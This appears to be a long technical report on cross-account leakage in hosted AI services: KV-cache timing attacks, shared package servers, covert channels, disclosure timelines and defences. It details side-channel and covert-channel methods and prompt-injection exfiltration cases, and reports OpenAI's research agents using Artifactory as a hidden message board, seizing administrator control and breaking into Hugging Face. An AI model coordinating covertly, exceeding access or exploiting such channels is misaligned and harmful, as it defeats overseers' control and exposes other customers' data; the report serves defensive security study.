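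### Whether this was the server in Check Point's study

Both cases involved an internal Artifactory server at OpenAI, a login that was meant for downloading packages but could also write, and messages stored in properties. OpenAI calls the research sandboxes' login a "reader" credential, and Willison found the username "reader" in ChatGPT's containers. These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that customers' sandboxes and OpenAI's research agents shared one server.

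ChatGPT probably did not depend on the research server. OpenAI says the server was in its research environment and reports no effect on customer data or on the functioning or availability of its products. The server failed on July 4 and was offline the next day. If ChatGPT had depended on it, customers would have been unable to install libraries during that time. OpenAI's table of events also mentions a second Artifactory server. TechRadar writes that OpenAI retired "the specific internal Artifactory instance" in Check Point's research, but neither that article nor eSecurity Planet's identifies that instance as the research server.

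OpenAI has not explicitly confirmed that the two were separate. If they were, the same weakness existed in at least two installations, and replacing one server would not have protected the users of the other.

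## Measurements of leakage through shared caches and hardware

OpenAI was able to retire a package service, but no provider can afford a separate model server for every customer. Accounts therefore still share the machines that run their sandboxes and models. Researchers have measured what one customer can learn about another through those machines, mostly by using side channels.

### How a fast reply reveals an earlier prompt

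A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing every later token. The server stores these in a key-value cache and can reuse them when a later request begins with the same text, which makes the reply faster. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

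If all accounts share the cache, a fast reply means that somebody recently sent a text with the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that sell developers access to models. They used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which no stranger could have sent by chance. They then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the reply. For comparison, they also timed replies to new random prompts, taking 250 measurements of each kind.

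Gu and colleagues compared the two sets of response times with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of replies in each set that arrived before a given time, and finds the time at which the two shares differ most. It then calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if the server had cached nothing. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in 100 million. With 250 times in each set, the largest difference must be somewhat more than 25 percentage points to meet that standard.

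Researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 companies they tested, and seven of those shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. The researchers notified the companies in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the study appeared.

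A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test can miss caching. DeepSeek disclosed in its replies that it had used cached text, yet the researchers found no difference in its response times. They used those disclosures to confirm that DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate.

### Testing a guess about someone else's prompt

Suppose Ann and Ben use a service that still shares one cache, and Ann has asked it to check a long merger contract. Ben has the same standard contract but does not know the buyer, whose name appears near the top. He inserts "Northwind" as a guess, sends the contract and times the reply. If the guess is right, the server can reuse its work on the whole document and reply sooner. If it is wrong, the match ends at the name and the server has to process everything after it.

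Suppose also that replies take an average of 300 milliseconds after a right guess and 400 after a wrong one, each with a standard deviation of 50. If Ben takes any reply under 350 milliseconds to mean he is right, he will recognise 84% of right guesses and wrongly accept 16% of wrong ones. If he already thought Northwind was 50% likely to be the buyer, a fast reply would raise that to 84%. But if Northwind were one of a hundred equally likely buyers, the same reply would raise its probability only from 1% to about 5%.

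Ben cannot simply repeat the test, because his own request has put the Northwind version in the cache. If he waits for that copy to expire, Ann's will probably have expired too.

The example favours Ben because one right name lets the server reuse thousands of tokens. If he were guessing an unfamiliar text one token at a time, each right guess would save the server only one token of work. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token and did not extract a prompt. They thought it would be easier to guess the private details filled into a known template.

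### Resellers that pool their customers

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that used the companies directly. Many developers instead use OpenRouter, a relay that offers many companies' models through one interface. It forwards requests under its own credentials, so all its customers appear to OpenAI or Groq as a single organisation.

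Fahey detected cache sharing between accounts at all three companies when using OpenRouter's default mode. The second account hit the cache in every test at Groq but in only 4.8% of tests at OpenAI. Customers' caches were separate again when they gave OpenRouter their own credentials for the underlying company.

Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025, but the sharing continued. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 widely used models on OpenRouter from the week ending August 1, 2026. For 12 of them, one account could detect another's cached text on at least one route. Those 12 carried a third of the 28 models' traffic. Eleven others gave inconclusive results and four were not tested, so the true number may be higher. An assistant built on such a relay could expose its users in the same way, even if the company running the model separates its own customers correctly.

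These tests can often use the number of input tokens that came from the cache instead of response times. Many services include this number in each reply because customers pay less for cached tokens, and it is far less noisy than a response time.

### Recovering a text the attacker does not have

Several groups have gone beyond testing guesses and reconstructed prompts, mostly on servers they ran themselves. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies. Some servers give priority to the waiting request with the longest cached opening. The attacker surrounds each guess at the next token with dummy requests, and the reply to a correct guess comes back ahead of its place in the queue. The attacker then adds that token to the known text and guesses the next one.

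*OptiLeak* (2026) reduces the number of guesses by training a language model to predict the terms that matter in medical and financial prompts, such as those an ordinary model predicts poorly. Two earlier attacks, Early Bird and InputSnatch, time the reply to each guess. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) and *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) collect the figures for these attacks. The table combines those figures with the result of a live test from KeyPooling.

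| Attack | Reported result | Attacker's requests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | Recognised 99% of cache hits, with 0.3% false alarms | About 113 per token | A model trained to predict the next token |
| InputSnatch | Exact text in 62% of medical cases and 43–100% of legal ones | 300 to 600 for calibration, then more for each field | Likely candidates for each field |
| PromptPeek | Token-by-token recovery, stable up to about 200 users at once | Batches of dummies around each guess | A queue that favours the longest match |
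| OptiLeak | Up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token than earlier methods | 20 guesses and 40 dummies at a time | The same queue, and training on similar text |
| KeyPooling | Eight words out of eight, each from a list of four | 128, or 258 with controls | An exact count of cached tokens |

The success rates are not comparable, because each study chose its own texts and conditions. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives 100% for PromptPeek, Early Bird and InputSnatch, which does not fit the lower figures for InputSnatch. Gu and colleagues were sceptical of Early Bird's extraction results. Early Bird ran the extraction locally, without network delays, and cleared the cache between measurements, which an outsider cannot do.

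The KeyPooling result is the most realistic, because it came from a commercial relay and an unmodified model. The researchers controlled both accounts. One account sent a long known text followed by eight secret words, and the other recovered the words in order. Each secret word was one of four, so there were 65,536 possible messages, or 16 bits.

To deal with the problem that stopped Gu and colleagues, the attacker's account sent each guess in two versions, one continuing the victim's text and the other continuing a similar text the victim had never sent. Measured relative to the second version, the cached token count was one higher for the correct word than for the three other candidates. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure without the victim's request.

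The same procedure would need 98,370 requests to recover eight words from a list of 2,048. In two other live runs with eight candidates per word, one reply in each run missed the cache, and the method stopped without giving an answer. The experiment shows that someone can recover a short secret from a small set of possibilities, which is far less than being able to read a stranger's conversation.

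### What happens on a busy server

A busy server makes response times harder to interpret, because a request may wait in the queue for longer than the time the cache could save. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that response times for cached and new prompts became almost indistinguishable at high request rates. The difference was easiest to see with long shared openings, large models and slower chips. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size at one commercial provider, possibly because a provider can run larger models on more hardware.

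Abu Bakar measured the effect on a server with real users, running an eight-billion-parameter model under vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With only ordinary traffic, the cached prompt was faster than the uncached one 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate fell to 63% with two additional artificial users and 59% with eight.

Sun and Xiao found a better signal than the reply to the guess itself, so a popular service is not safe simply because it is busy. Servers process requests in steps, each with room for a fixed number of tokens, such as 2,048. When the cache covers part of a guess, that part takes up no room, and every request waiting behind it moves forward. The attacker sends short requests just before and after the guess, then counts how many steps the server takes to finish them. Queueing delays do not affect the count much, as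 long as few requests from other users arrive during the burst, which lasts less than a tenth of a second.

Sun and Xiao report their results as an advantage, the share of cached texts the attacker identifies minus the share of new texts the attacker mistakes for cached ones. Ben's advantage in the example is 0.68. On a test server replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure at up to half of capacity, one guess at a text of 256 tokens or more gave an advantage of at least 0.98. Timing the guess's own reply gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for texts of 1,024 tokens at a quarter and half of capacity, which agrees with Abu Bakar's finding. A reading took 20 to 176 requests, depending on the text's length.

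An attacker guessing among many alternatives still gets false alarms. Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive result would be correct at least 62% of the time if one guess in a hundred were right, and at least 14% of the time if one in a thousand were. They also tested a system that answered questions from a collection of documents. At half load, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question was right 85% of the time about which of four candidate passages the victim had retrieved.

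Having many servers protects a large service better than its traffic does. When four test servers took requests in turn, a single guess usually went to a server that did not hold the victim's text, and the attacker's advantage fell to 0.11 or less. Users lose the benefit of the cache for the same reason. To keep that benefit, a provider will send each request to the server that already holds its opening text. With this policy, the attacker's advantage on four servers was between 0.60 and 0.98. At higher loads, the attack sometimes failed because the server had already discarded the victim's text to free memory.

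Sun and Xiao tested only whether a known text was in the cache and did not reconstruct prompts under load. Their servers also let different accounts share a cache, and the main commercial providers now say they do not allow this.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to give each account its own part of the cache. The server can do this by mixing a value tied to the account, called a salt, into the key it uses to look up stored work. An identical prompt from another account then doesn't match the first account's stored work. vLLM offers this as an option. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI still separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic recently began separating them by workspace.

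Separating users' caches makes the server repeat work, and estimates of how much vary. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. AI agents, however, often begin every request with thousands of tokens of identical instructions. Sun, Cai and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests behind such instructions and estimated that full separation would raise input costs to between 2.29 and 3.14 times those of a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. This policy depends on someone marking the public part correctly.

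Other designs try to decide automatically what is safe to share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes SafeKV, which isolates text that a detector considers sensitive. Abu Bakar quotes a result in which SafeKV cut the added delay before the first token from 50% to 12% on a 235-billion-parameter model. *CachePrune* (2026) makes the decision for individual tokens, but neither design can protect a secret that the detector misses.

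CacheSolidarity ignores the meaning of the text. It lets a second account reuse the cached opening of a prompt once, then flags that opening and stops outsiders from reusing what follows. Pennas and colleagues measured up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than with full separation between accounts. They acknowledged that an attacker whose first guess is right would succeed, and estimated that about 3% of prompts containing secrets were exposed in this way. Sun and Xiao's attack needs only that first guess. They detected a correct guess with an advantage of 0.98 and could also read the flags, so the defence had created a new channel for leaks.

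*Mirage* (2026) obscures response times after it detects many guesses branching from the same opening, so a single well-chosen guess would not trigger it. Adding random delays to every reply also works poorly. Sun and Xiao needed average delays of between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, which could add more time than the cache saves.

Researchers have also proved that any speedup one customer gets because of another customer's requests reveals information about the other customer. A provider that allows no leakage can still save computing time through a shared cache, but it has to hold back every reply until it would have been ready without sharing.

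### Leftover memory and neighbours on the same machine

Other leaks require the attacker's code to run on the same chip as the victim's. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) concerns local memory, a small, fast area that a graphics chip uses as a scratchpad. In the test, a "writer" program repeatedly filled this memory with recognisable values, and a "listener" program repeatedly read it without first writing to it. If the chip did not clear the memory between programs, the listener could find the writer's values. On such a chip, an attacker could collect data that a language model had left in local memory and recover parts of its replies.

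This was a plain isolation failure, since the attacker read the data directly rather than inferring it from timing. Clearing the memory before the next program starts prevents the leak. The attack requires permission to run programs on the graphics chip, which an assistant's users normally don't have.

When a model runs on a laptop, the software that converts its tokens back into text leaves traces in the processor's cache, which can also reveal the model's output. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that first has the model repeat chosen tokens to learn what traces they leave. After 250 such requests, which took about six minutes, the attack succeeded more than 55% of the time. Hosted assistants run the model and users' code on different machines, so code in a sandbox would not have access to the cache.

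A user's sandbox could run on the same machine as another customer's. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get a program onto the same cloud machine as a chosen victim's. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that older ways of detecting a shared machine had stopped working, but that programs on the same machine still slowed each other down enough to reveal that they shared it. Getting onto a target's machine remained cheap and simple at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

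Short-lived cloud functions are closer to an assistant's sandboxes. These are small programs that a cloud company starts on demand, adding copies as requests increase. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) reports a test on Microsoft's Azure Functions in which the attacker created 64 functions and called them in bursts. Azure spread the copies over about 230 machines on average. In all five attempts, at least one of those machines was also running the victim's function. The five attempts together cost less than $25.

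The researchers made five attempts against a victim they had set up themselves, which is not enough to establish a precise success rate. An attacker who shares a machine with a victim still needs a leak to exploit. An assistant's provider may limit how many sessions an account can open, or give each session its own virtual machine, as Microsoft does for Copilot. But if an attacker can start hundreds of sandboxes, relying on chance to keep them away from a particular customer is weak protection.

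### When the sender cooperates

Any of these shared caches can also serve as a covert channel, and leaking data is much easier when the sender and receiver cooperate. They can agree on texts in advance, choose ones that produce a large difference, and resend any message that arrives damaged.

The fastest laboratory channels use the processor's cache. *BandwidthBreach* (2023) reports about 10 million bits per second between programs on one desktop processor, enough to send the 600,000-character document from the earlier examples in half a second. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) reports 2.9 million bits per second, with an error rate of about 1%, on a cache design that compresses its contents. A standard method reached 220,000. The sending and receiving programs have to run on the same processor at the same time. *BandwidthBreach*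 warns that real-world noise may slow the channel and cause more errors, so these figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts of speeds in a cloud.

The sender and receiver can also be on different machines. In an experiment from *Page Cache Attacks* (2019), the sender controlled which parts of a file a web server held in memory. The receiver, four network hops away, requested the file and inferred each bit from the delay. The sender transmitted 4,000 bits this way several times.

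Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured a covert channel between two users of an AI image service. They tested their own copy of an Adobe system rather than a commercial service. The system saves time by starting a new image from a half-finished earlier one with a similar description. To send a 1, the sender requested a picture that combined an agreed rare word with a dog. The receiver later requested a picture using the same word without mentioning a dog. If the picture arrived quickly and contained a dog, the receiver read a 1, and otherwise a 0.

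The receiver got 97.8% of the bits right, so a 1,600-bit summary would contain about 35 errors. Each bit took 9.8 seconds to send and 8.2 to receive, so the summary would take eight hours to transfer if the two sides handled one image at a time. They would need 1,600 rare words, whereas the researchers tested ten. The saved images lasted up to 44 hours in a replay of real users' requests, so the receiver could collect the message long after the sender had left.

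Nobody appears to have measured a comparable channel through the model cache of ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The audits of prompt caching come closest, because one account sends an agreed text and another detects it, which amounts to sending one bit. But the audits tested services for developers, who control the whole prompt from its first token.

Each request to a hosted assistant begins with the provider's instructions, often followed by the user's settings and the conversation so far. Even if the provider shared its cache between accounts, text that a hijacked session added at the end would match a request from another account only if everything before it were identical. To pass data through the cache, the hijacked session would have to make the assistant start a new request with an opening that the receiver could reproduce exactly.

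## How the flaws are found, reported and fixed

The audits of prompt caches and Bukhteyev's study of ChatGPT used the same experiment with two accounts. It requires no access to the provider's code, and a positive result is hard for the provider to dispute.

### Testing with two accounts

A researcher starts by listing what code in a sandbox can reach, such as a package service, a name resolver, part of the host's disk or a few permitted internet addresses. Much of this list comes from the sandbox's own settings. Willison, for example, learned of OpenAI's package service from the settings that pointed the installers to it. Error messages are less reliable, because a command that appears to fail can still send data out, as BeyondTrust (2026) found on AgentCore, so someone also has to check whether data arrives at the receiving end.

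The researcher then compares what the sandbox is allowed to do in each place with what it needs to do. Installing a library requires only reading, but IlSoftware.it reports that the login in ChatGPT's containers could also change properties. Such extra permissions often have mundane causes. For example, on AgentCore, the part that runs code and the gateway that connects agents to other services accept the same kind of role, so a company can easily assign one role to both. BeyondTrust notes that a gateway may need to read stored secrets, but the part that runs code does not.

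A surplus permission is only grounds for suspicion, so the researcher then tests whether it connects two accounts. The researcher generates a random marker outside the assistant, confirms that the second account cannot already read it, writes it from the first account and tries to read it from the second. The marker should be random because the assistant reports the result, and a language model may produce a plausible output instead of repeating the one it received. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so if the second account returns the right one, the data must have passed between the accounts. The accounts should also belong to separate organisations, because providers deliberately share some caches within an organisation.

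A test that finds no leak is much weaker evidence than one that finds a leak. Suppose a provider runs four separate copies of a package service and assigns each sandbox to one of them at random. A single test misses the channel 75% of the time because the two sandboxes get different copies, and ten tests with fresh sandboxes all miss it about 6% of the time. Each test also covers only one feature. A researcher who found that files stayed separate would have learned nothing about folder names, which OpenAI's agents used after they lost the ability to write files.

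The test is ethically safe because the researcher owns both accounts and the marker is meaningless. Reading a real customer's email would harm them and prove nothing more about the boundary. Researchers still need to be careful on a shared server, where listing the contents may reveal what strangers have downloaded, and testing a login lockout could stop them from installing anything. The provider should run that kind of test itself, on a copy of the system.

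### Testing with AI models

A single test shows only how a service behaved that day. OpenAI says gaps can open when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Since the July 2026 incident, the company has been developing tools that use its models to regularly test the security of its research environments. It is also working toward agents that run mock attacks continuously and with more autonomy. The tests will cover supporting services and configuration as well as the software.

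The two-account test can be automated because a program can judge the result. Running it daily would reveal a newly opened channel of a known kind within about a day. Models can also search for channels that nobody has listed, and OpenAI's agents have already shown some ability to do this. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* reports that JFrog fixed nine flaws in Artifactory after the incident, and that the official records credit eight of them to OpenAI researchers. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* attributes all nine discoveries to OpenAI's models.

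JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) estimates that the whole chain of events behind those discoveries used three million GPU hours, or about $6 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Most of that computing time went to attempts to solve test tasks, so a search aimed at one server should cost far less, though the discoveries do not show that it would be cheap. Such a search would also need firm limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also hacked real systems in tests before release.

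In June, OpenAI's responders saw agents using Artifactory as a message board but let the test continue. Under the new procedure OpenAI describes, its most severe alerts summon staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing rules that treat unauthorised coordination between separate runs as a possible reason to escalate. These plans are for its research systems. An equivalent for ChatGPT would need an alarm for data passing between customers' sandboxes.

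### From report to repair

Outside researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the provider time to fix it and then publish the details. Many allow about 90 days, a period that Google's Project Zero team made common. The record for assistants and the software around them varies widely.

| Flaw | Report to the company | Repair | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, name lookups | May 26, 2025 | June 6, 2025 | After the repair |
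| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak email attack | June 2025 | By early August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Amazon AgentCore, name lookups | September 1, 2025 | April 15, 2026 | March 16, 2026 |
| Claude, file uploads | October 25, 2025 | Date not public | By October 30, 2025 |
| ChatGPT, name lookups | Date not public | February 20, 2026 | March 30, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, package service | Date not public (found in June 2026) | Before the study was complete | September 8, 2026 |
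| Artifactory, route to administrator control | July 6, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 27, 2026 |

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code in 11 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The programming assistant ran certain network commands without asking the user, and an attacker could use them to leak data through DNS lookups. OpenAI took longer to fix ShadowLeak. Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the flaw as resolved only on September 3, about a month after fixing it.

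Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 226 days to close the leak. BeyondTrust's timeline shows that AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS withdrew its November fix, citing unspecified "other factors", and promised a more robust one, but gave up on December 23. BeyondTrust published 83 days later, and AWS closed the leak 30 days after that. Publicity probably helped bring about the repair, since AWS had decided against one before publication. But BeyondTrust released its attack code while the leak was still open, which showed attackers the method at the same time as it alerted customers who had relied on the advertised isolation that they needed to act.

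It is unknown how long OpenAI took to fix the flaw involving ChatGPT's name lookups after learning of it. OpenAI already knew of the problem when Check Point Research reported it, so even the date of that report would not show when OpenAI found out. Publication came 38 days after the fix, but the wait did not leave users exposed because OpenAI had made the change on its own servers.

The package-service channel is even harder to use as evidence of how quickly flaws are fixed. eSecurity Planet reports that the channel was no longer available when Check Point completed its report. TechRadar reports that OpenAI confirmed the server's retirement after Check Point disclosed its findings, but this does not establish that the disclosure caused the retirement. In July OpenAI was removing Artifactory from its research sandboxes for other reasons, and it may have retired ChatGPT's server as part of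 the same effort. If so, it is unknown how quickly OpenAI would have acted on Bukhteyev's report alone.

JFrog announced its fixes on July 27, three weeks after OpenAI's first report. That report covered only the flaw that had let agents gain administrator control. OpenAI found others while investigating the later break-in, so JFrog had less time to fix those. Three weeks is not unusual for software that many companies run themselves, because a hasty patch can break their systems. But JFrog itself has said that a vendor who "sits on" such a flaw for weeks gives attackers a gift.

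JFrog also claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That event cannot be the first intrusion, because agents exploited the administrator flaw on June 26, nine days before OpenAI discovered it, and the server OpenAI rebuilt on July 6 still had other flaws. The claim might fit the alert of July 19, but by then the agents had been inside for weeks.

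### Which flaws get a public number

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry has an identifier, made up of a year and a number, and usually describes the flaw and the affected software versions. Companies that run the software can then check whether they need to update, and people discussing the flaw can use the identifier to be sure they mean the same one.

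The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists the safe version in each of six release lines for CVE-2026-82329, a later Artifactory flaw, and warns that attackers are already exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on September 2. An administrator who had installed July's fix in version 7.161.15 could see from the advisory that the new flaw required 7.161.20.

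A CVE entry rates how dangerous a flaw is in the product generally, but the danger may differ in a particular installation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026) describes an Artifactory flaw that let a user with limited access write to restricted internal metadata. The entry rules out any effect on confidentiality. That is reasonable for a company whose users all work together, but in a service that keeps strangers apart, an unexpected ability to write can create a covert channel if another user can read what was written. Whether this flaw could have created one depends on who could read the metadata. ChatGPT's property channel may not have involved a product flaw, since Artifactory is meant to let users with the right permission set properties. The mistake was to give every customer's sandbox that permission.

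A flaw in a hosted service often gets no CVE, mainly because the provider updates the only running version and users have nothing to update themselves. Claude Code and ChatGPT both had flaws that leaked data through DNS lookups. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and its flaw received CVE-2025-55284 and was fixed in version 1.0.4, even though most copies update automatically. Check Point Research gives no CVE for the ChatGPT flaw.

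A flaw in a hosted service can still receive a CVE number. Microsoft issued one for the Azure flaw that Lahav exploited from Copilot's sandbox. A public number would give researchers and customers a fixed record of what went wrong, even if nobody had to install a fix. Flaws without one are also missing from systems that depend on CVEs. Security Arsenal notes that Check Point's September finding has no CVE and is not on CISA's list of exploited flaws. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE, so its absence is not evidence of whether anyone exploited it.

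### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Amazon argued that AgentCore was working as intended, because code under the "Sandbox" setting needed name lookups to use S3 storage. In the statement that BeyondTrust reproduces, Amazon pointed out that customers who wanted complete isolation could choose VPC mode, which runs the code inside a private network they control. Amazon also recommended a firewall to filter lookups (The Hacker News, 2026).

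AWS was constrained because customers needed access to S3, but that access requires lookups of only Amazon's own names, not every domain on the internet. AWS had also originally advertised the setting as complete isolation, so customers who believed the description had no reason to set up a private network. The researcher received a $100 gift card for reporting the flaw. AWS scored its severity at 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high, and tried to repair it before declaring it intended, which also weakened the company's argument.

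Anthropic's dispute with Rehberger over the Claude upload attack was shorter. He reported the attack through HackerOne, which handles such reports for other companies, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* explains that Anthropic had classed the attack as a model safety issue. Five days later, after public discussion, Anthropic confirmed that such data theft was in scope and attributed the closure to what Embrace The Red calls a "process hiccup".

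Anthropic's documentation had warned that the feature could leak data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. This advice relied on users recognising an attack while it was happening. When the same upload route worked in Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor published its demonstration because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left users to manage it. PromptArmor quoted the objection that it is unfair to expect ordinary people who do not program to spot signs of prompt injection. The objection is reasonable for Cowork, which Anthropic encouraged people to use for organising their desktops.

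These reports are hard to handle partly because they combine two faults. First, the model follows an instruction it should have ignored, which providers can make less likely but not impossible. Then the sandbox lets the data leave, which an engineer can usually prevent. Paying for every successful prompt injection would be an endless expense, but a company that rejects every report involving prompt injection will miss ordinary mistakes in its network rules.

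The companies' bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, differ on which flaws qualify, and their rules change. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it excluded code that only ran inside the Python sandbox, since running code was the feature, and asked people who thought they had escaped the sandbox to supply evidence of the machine they had reached. Microsoft's first AI programme, later that year, excluded injected instructions whose output only the attacker saw. Google's rules of October 2025 exclude prompt injection as a category but cover attacks that leak a victim's sensitive data or make unwanted changes in the victim's account. Anthropic's correction to Rehberger moved the company toward Google's position of judging an attack more by its consequences than by its method.

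By that standard, a report about a channel between accounts should lead with the marker test, because nobody can dismiss its result as the model behaving badly. The stolen email can then illustrate the harm. A researcher who shows only that code in their own sandbox can change a property may be told that sandboxes are supposed to run code.

### What the public record leaves out

The published cases include only flaws that someone found, reported and chose to describe. OpenAI had already found the name-lookup problem described in Check Point's study, but the public learned of it only through Check Point. Providers presumably fix other flaws without announcing them. A long list of cases may therefore mean that a company's products are weak, or that many people examine them and the company allows publication. ChatGPT appears often in the published cases, but it is also the best-known target.

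A provider's list of repaired flaws would be more informative if it also included how many outside reports described flaws the provider already knew about. Suppose outsiders report 20 flaws and the provider had already found 15 of them. If the two searches were independent, this would suggest that the provider's own search finds about 75% of such flaws. The true share would probably be lower, because both sides tend to find the easy ones.

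Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to choose alarming examples and describe the worst case. After the study of name lookups, Check Point's Eli Smadja told The Hacker News (2026) that people should not "assume AI tools are secure by default", and the article concluded that organisations need their own security layer, a kind of product Check Point sells. The researchers' measurements can still be right, and others confirmed BeyondTrust's. Claims about success rates need more caution. The 100% figure for ShadowLeak, which Hackread repeats from Radware, applies to the attack after its developers had refined the wording until it worked.

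Providers have the opposite incentive, and they hold most of the evidence. "No evidence of exploitation" may mean that a company searched complete records and found nothing, or that the records could not have shown an attack. To show an attack on the package service, a log would have had to record each change to a property and the account behind it. If all the containers used one login, the log would have listed every customer under the same name, and OpenAI would have had to match each entry to a container and then to an account. OpenAI would also have had to keep the log when it retired the server. In the July incident, it preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory server before rebuilding it. Outside reviewers can check such records only as far as the company allows, as in the review of that incident.

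### What users were told

None of the published accounts of the package-service channel mentions a notice to individual ChatGPT users. AWS changed its documentation, which informed only customers who reread it. JFrog told companies that run their own copy of Artifactory to update, but for the three weeks before that, they did not know it had a flaw that agents had already exploited at OpenAI. An earlier warning would have let them restrict access to their servers, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

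Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company responsible for personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A breach means that someone's data was actually lost, altered, disclosed or accessed without permission. A flaw that researchers demonstrated only on their own accounts would not normally count as a breach, so OpenAI may not have had to notify ChatGPT's users.

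The rule works badly when a leak leaves no trace, because a company does not have to report a breach it never detects. The same regulation requires appropriate security, which gives companies some reason to keep good logs, but users cannot check whether they do. A provider could state when the channel was open, which records it searched and whether those records would have shown an attack. People whose mailboxes were within reach could then decide whether to replace the passwords and keys stored in them, since retiring a server does not replace those credentials.

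## Which forms of separation close which channels

A defence works if it stops one account from changing a shared resource, stops another from detecting the change, or removes the resource. Retiring a shared server, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's package service, closes every channel through it. But users still want to install libraries, so the provider usually needs a replacement, which may open another channel.

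### Doing without a shared package service

A provider can build libraries into the sandbox's image, the stored disk from which every new sandbox starts. Code then has no reason to contact a package service, so the service's properties, lockouts and folder names cannot carry data between accounts. Anthropic's containers for developers offer only preinstalled libraries. Users cannot use any library the provider left out, and the provider has to rebuild the image whenever a library needs a security fix.

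Even when libraries are built into the image, containers on one host may read the same image file from a single copy in memory. The speed of a read can then reveal whether another container recently used that part of the file. But the sender and receiver must be on the same host at about the same time, which is much harder to arrange than two visits to a central server.

Alternatively, each account can have its own package service. Users keep the full choice of libraries, and Ann can write any label she likes because Ben never sees her copy. Running a copy for every customer all the time would be expensive, so a provider would probably start one with the sandbox and delete it afterwards. Each new copy would start empty. If all the copies fetched libraries through one central cache, Ann's download could still make Ben's faster, so the channel would now run through that cache.

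### A package service that nobody can change

A read-only mirror is a copy of a library collection. The provider updates it, and sandboxes can only download from it. If nothing a sandbox does affects the stored content, that content meets Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference condition.

Read-only access to a software library mirror is not enough to prevent leaks between accounts, because on an ordinary caching server even a download changes which copies are stored. The provider has to fill the mirror in advance, refuse requests for anything else and hide by-products such as download counts. The mirror must then either hold the whole public collection or omit rare libraries, and new releases arrive only with the next update.

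After OpenAI's partial repair in July 2026, agents could still pass messages by creating folders. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by a specialist in Linux containers, argues that even the seemingly harmless ability to create a folder with an arbitrary name now needs to be blocked. A safer design refuses every request by default, then permits only listing a library's versions and downloading one of them, which is all an installer needs. If the server accepts only names already in the mirror and keeps no visible record of failures, agents cannot use an invented name as a message.

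Giving each session its own short-lived credentials does not close a channel by itself, because two sessions with different credentials can still pass messages if both can use the same property. Separate credentials do let the server confine each session to its own area and let engineers see in the logs which session made a change. Their short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

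### Separate lockouts, quotas and caches

A read-only mirror can still have a login lockout that affects everyone. Giving each session its own username only partly fixes this, because Ann could guess Ben's username and lock him out by failing to log in with it. The server should count failed logins by the sandbox that sent them, regardless of the username. This has little downside, since sandboxes in normal use log in automatically.

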